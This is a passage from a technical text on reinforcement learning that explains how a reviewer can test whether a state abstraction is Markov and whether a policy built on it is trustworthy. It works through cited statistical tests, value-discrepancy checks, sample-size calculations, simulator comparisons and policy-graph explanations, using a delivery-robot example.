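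Progress matters more here because their method compares the success rates of two actions directly. Suppose action a succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts with the lamp and in 0 of 2 without it, while action b succeeds in 2 of 2 with the lamp and in 2 of 8 without it. Action b does better in both situations, but when the two are grouped together, a succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and b in only 40 per cent. The same reversal made treatment look harmful in the block of mild and severe patients.

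Zhang and colleagues compared their method with GraphGPO, which derives credit from a graph of recorded steps. With Qwen2.5 models, their method's average success rate was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher than GraphGPO's on ALFWorld and WebShop. With two Qwen3 models on WebShop, it was 4.0 and 5.2 points higher. Each result is an average over three training runs, and some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On WebShop, the checklist also uses information from the program that scores the task, which may account for part of the improvement. But in separate tests of the grouping rule, matching steps on both state and progress gave higher average success than matching on either alone in all four settings.

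## Checking an abstraction before trusting its policy

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a policy can seldom compare it directly with the ground-optimal one. If the policy comes with only logs of abstract states, the reviewer can run only a few tests. Stronger tests are possible with the raw variables, the training pipeline or a simulator.

### With logged data only

If the abstract states are Markov, history adds nothing to predictions based on the current state and action. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this into a statistical test. One model predicts the future from the current state and action, and another predicts the past from the same information. The test then averages the product

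(error in predicting the future) × (error in predicting the past).

Under the Markov property, this average should be close to zero because the past adds no information about the future once the current state is known. The test repeats the calculation for many random functions of the states and several time gaps, then compares the largest result with a threshold chosen to control the rate of false alarms. If the Markov property holds, the true average is zero even when only one of the two models is accurate, so the test tolerates some error in fitting them.

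Shi and colleagues ran a test for the Markov property on 500 simulations of diabetes patients whose blood sugar depended on the previous four hours. When the state included all four hours, the false alarm rate was close to the chosen 5 or 10 per cent in almost all cases. In another task, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70 per cent of the time. With 50 to 200 recorded games and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the test detected that the sounds were not Markov well over half the time in almost all settings. It missed some violations, so passing the test on a small dataset is weak evidence that a state is Markov.

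The test can also help choose how much history to keep. On real data from six diabetes patients, the p-values for states covering one, two, three and four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. With a cut-off of 0.01, the procedure stopped at four hours. The four-hour policy also had the highest estimated value of the ten lengths tried, −52.6 compared with −90.8 for one hour, though eight hours came close at −54.9. The p-value of 0.068 means only that these data give no clear evidence that more history is needed, so four hours may still not be enough.

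*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no test. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler regressions then predict the forest's errors, one with the two previous steps as extra inputs and one without. The score is the fraction by which the extra history reduces the prediction error.

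To test the score, Mysore added noise that carried over from one step to the next. As the carry-over increased, the score rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. It fell in 8, mostly in tasks with few variables, because the forest had already fitted the noise, leaving nothing for the regressions to detect. The method also has no established error rates. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but an abstraction with a low score may still be flawed.

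The score did work in a pole-balancing task with the velocities hidden. It was 0.42 on data from a trained policy, compared with 0.00 when the velocities were visible. The standard policy earned 43 of 500 points without the velocities, and adding the two previous observations restored the full 500. On data from a random policy, however, the score was only 0.002, so it also depends on which policy gathered the data.

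Tests that predict only the next abstract state would miss the delivery robot's problem. Without a battery reading, the robot has a single abstract state, so the next state is always easy to predict and the violation is only in the rewards. Shi and colleagues suggest covering rewards by adding the latest one to the state, but here that would hide the problem. A reward of 10 means the battery is now low, so the enlarged state is Markov even though the policy does not receive the reward as an input. The reviewer should predict the reward without giving the model inputs that the policy lacks.

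### Comparing two estimates of the same value

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) introduces the λ-discrepancy, a measure based on values instead of predictions. It compares two estimates of the return of the policy that produced the data. The one-step estimate adds the reward to the discounted value of the next abstract state, while the Monte Carlo estimate averages the full returns that followed the current one. The two estimates agree if the abstract states are Markov.

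In the example of the two delivery doors, the left corridor leads to a reward of 10 and the right corridor to a reward of 2. If the logged policy goes left half the time, the state that merges the two doors has an average value of 6.

| Corridor | One-step estimate | Monte Carlo estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 3.6 |
| Right | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 3.6 |

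The two estimates also rank the corridors in opposite orders, so in this case the check reveals which decision is wrong.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP, and that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does. The exceptions can matter in practice. For example, a policy that always goes left reaches only door A, so the discrepancy computed from its logs is zero.

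In a few problems, the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the observations are not Markov. In one example, the agent sees two colours in a row and must then go up if they match and down if they do not. The rewards are symmetrical, so each observation, taken alone, has an average return of zero under both estimates. Adding one bit of memory to the value estimates, even with random update rules, usually makes the discrepancy nonzero. The theory also assumes that the values have fully converged, so a small discrepancy on real data may be estimation error.

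False alarms can occur when the people who produced the logs saw information that φ drops. In the earlier two-doctor example, where each treatment earns 1, dropping the doctor's identity is safe. But patients treated on the first day usually have the doctor who treats more, so the Monte Carlo estimate for treating that day is 1.82, while the one-step estimate is 1.5.

The coin-toss representation passes all of these checks because it is Markov, even though it halves the best achievable reward. The checks compare the current abstract state with earlier ones, so they cannot detect information that is missing from all of them. A failed check does not prove that reward is lost either, since Hutter showed that some non-Markov abstractions keep the optimal policy. The practical response to a failed check is to add memory and see whether the return improves.

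### With the raw variables

If the logs also contain the variables that φ drops, the reviewer can split each block by a dropped variable, re-estimate the Q-values for each part, and compare the best actions. Splitting the coin-toss block by colour would show that the two parts need different actions.

Jong and Stone developed a test of whether merged states share a best action. They run Q-learning 25 times and compare the learned values of each pair of actions in each state with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed values. They reject a merger if every action is significantly worse than some alternative in at least one of the merged states. In their four-state task, the test rejected dropping X, with p-values of 0.001 or less, and accepted dropping Y, with p-values of 0.37 and 0.73.

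Yet dropping Y makes a worse policy optimal in the abstract model, because the two states with X = 1 have the same best action but different values. The reviewer should therefore compare both the best action and its value across the states being merged.

Testing variables one at a time can also mislead. If two sensors record the same important quantity, either can be dropped safely, but not both. A variable can also be safe to drop in some states but not in others. In Taxi, when the passenger was waiting at one corner, the destination passed the test for removal in all 25 cells. When the passenger was on board, it passed in only four.

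A reviewer who can't rerun the learning has to work with a fixed number of records. Suppose a dropped variable splits a block into parts s and t. Each action appears 50 times in each part, and the returns that follow have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the difference between two actions is then

4 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.8.

| Part | Estimated Q(a) − Q(b) | In standard errors | 90% confidence interval |
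|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1.0 | 1.25 | −0.3 to 2.3 |
| t | −0.5 | −0.63 | −1.8 to 0.8 |

The estimates favour a in s and b in t, but noise could easily explain both. One reasonable rule is to accept a reversal only if both differences are more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below about 5 per cent. If the true difference in t is 0.5, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires

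2 × 4² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 790

records of each action in t. The difference in s is twice as large, so it requires only a quarter as many. If t accounts for 10 per cent of the block's records and operators took action a in 5 per cent of those, the block needs about 158,000 records in total. The sepsis data provide about 12 per pair of state and action.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when the better treatment differs between groups of patients. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, two frequently used tests for such reversals are biased and not very powerful. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns that a non-significant difference within a group does not show that the treatments are equivalent, and recommends confidence intervals. With 50 records, for example, the interval for t doesn't let the reviewer rule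 out that choosing a loses 1.8 on every visit to t.

The calculation assumes independent records, but records from the same trajectory are related. Resampling whole trajectories gives a more realistic standard error. Searching 100 blocks for reversals on ten variables involves 1,000 comparisons, so finding reversals in one half of the data and confirming them in the other is safer. The selection test described earlier, from *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is an alternative.

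With an encoder, it may be unclear which variables to split on. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna train a mask over the inputs of the policy and value networks. The mask can indicate which variables the agent ignores, but because it is the same in every state, it could not show that the destination in Taxi matters only after pick-up.

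### With the training pipeline

A reviewer who can rerun the training can refit the policy with different random seeds, different numbers of clusters, and data gathered under other policies. Without new data, the reviewer can split the old logs by operator, site or year, which will also change the weights within blocks.

Refitted policies can earn similar returns and still choose different actions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) discusses how different models can reach similar error rates. In the sepsis experiments, policies from different clusterings recommended the same treatment only 26 per cent of the time. The reviewer should therefore also compare the actions each policy chooses in the same ground states.

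The agreement rate between two policies needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If there are two actions and each policy withholds treatment in 90 per cent of states, they would agree in 82 per cent of states by chance. Agreement is more informative when counted only among states where at least one policy treats. Disagreements matter most where the actions' estimated values are very different, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions loses little value.

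Refits can also agree on the wrong action. In the four-state task without Y, every refit would choose the dashed action, whatever the data. But the predicted return would change, which would warn the reviewer that the model depends on its weights. With the coin-toss representation, neither the action nor the predicted return would change, so the reviewer would get no such warning.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but rely on different features. Ensembles of these policies were more robust to changed conditions than single policies. Comparing refits in unusual states, such as the icy version of the maze, could reveal differences that don't appear in normal operation.

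### With a simulator

A simulator allows the reviewer to measure the value loss directly, provided that it includes the variables φ drops, which ICU-Sepsis does not. The measurement requires three returns from the same starting states:

1. Run the policy under review and average its returns.
2. Train a policy on the full ground state and average its returns.
3. Search among policies that act alike throughout each block, score them by their simulated returns, and keep the best.

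The return from step 2 minus the return from step 3 is the loss from what φ cannot express. The return from step 3 minus the return from step 1 is the loss from ranking policies wrongly. For the delivery robot, these are the losses of 41.4 and 53.3 calculated earlier.

The division can be wrong if a search misses the best policy. If the reviewer tried only deterministic policies in step 3, the best would be always charging, with a return of 0. The loss from expression would then appear to be 52.6 and the loss from ranking 42.1. A poor policy in step 2 would make the total loss look too small.

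*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) explains why step 3 should search over policies directly. A table of values with one entry per block and action can produce essentially the same policies as a direct search, so any difference in the final return comes from the search method. Let ε be the largest difference in an action's Q-value between two states in the same block, under any expressible policy. If the simulated starting states cover every block, policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy to raise its return, lose at most 2ε per step once no small change raises it further. Approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates block values and picks the best actions, can lose an amount proportional to ε / (1 − γ) per step.

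Russo's example has 200 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 1. An agent in one of the first 100 states can move towards state 1 without penalty or take a penalty to stay where it is. It should always move. Each of these states shares a block with one of the other 100 states, where staying earns 1 more. The abstraction can still express "always move", and policy gradient finds it. Policy iteration with equal weights also reaches an optimal policy in its second round, but then gets worse and ends up alternating between two bad policies. Under either, an agent that starts in state 100 moves at most once and then stays, losing about 31 per step, all of it because of ranking.

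If most of the loss comes from expression, the agent needs a finer φ or some memory. If most of it comes from ranking, the designer can keep φ and either deploy the policy from step 3 or try weights that match how often the policy visits each state.

### Explanations that merge states again

Reviewers often receive a summary of a policy instead of its full table or network. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) presents one such summary, an abstract policy graph, in which each node is a group of states and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. The algorithm first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then splits each group by state features until no feature has much effect on the policy's estimated value, and averages the transitions within each group.

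The graph adds a new abstraction on top of the old one. Each node groups only states in which the policy chooses the same action, so the graph can't show that another action would be better in some of them. The algorithm also discards recorded transitions in which the agent took a different action from the policy's, even though these could show that the other action was better.

For the robot that always delivers, the policy's value is −42.1 on a full battery and −57.9 on a low one. A coarse graph would put both battery states in one node labelled "deliver". A finer graph would give each state its own node, but both nodes would still be labelled "deliver", and charging would not appear. Either graph would describe the policy accurately, but neither would show that the policy is wrong.

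A more useful graph would also show, for each node, the range of the chosen action's advantage over the best alternative. Under Q\*, delivering is 5.3 better than charging when the battery is full and 20 worse when it is low. Calculating this range requires the raw variables and records of other actions.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) note that making an explanation easier to understand tends to make it less reliable. They measure both qualities and suggest grouping the states differently if the balance is poor. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that abstract policy graphs were evaluated computationally, with explanations growing linearly while the number of states grew exponentially. A small graph is easier to read, but its size does not show whether it helps people find mistakes.

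Some teams deploy a simplified version of the policy itself, such as a decision tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) warns that the simplified policy can deviate from the one the agent learned. The reviewer should therefore run the checks on the version the team will deploy.

### What the designer should record

Many of these checks are impossible if the designer keeps only the finished policy. At a minimum, the record should list the merged variables, the source of the weights, the reward for which the merger was justified and any known exceptions. For the delivery robot it might look like this:

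| Item | Entry | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Merged variables | Battery level dropped, with no memory in its place; raw readings kept in the logs | A sensor or a memory becomes available |
| Source of the weights | Old logs, with a full battery in 90% of records because staff topped it up by hand | Staff change how they charge the robot, or a new policy goes into use |
| Reward | 10 for a delivery, −20 for a tow, 0 for charging; discount factor 0.9 | Any of these numbers changes |
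| Known exceptions | The battery is always low straight after a successful delivery, when the robot should charge | Tows become more frequent, or the robot gets a different battery |
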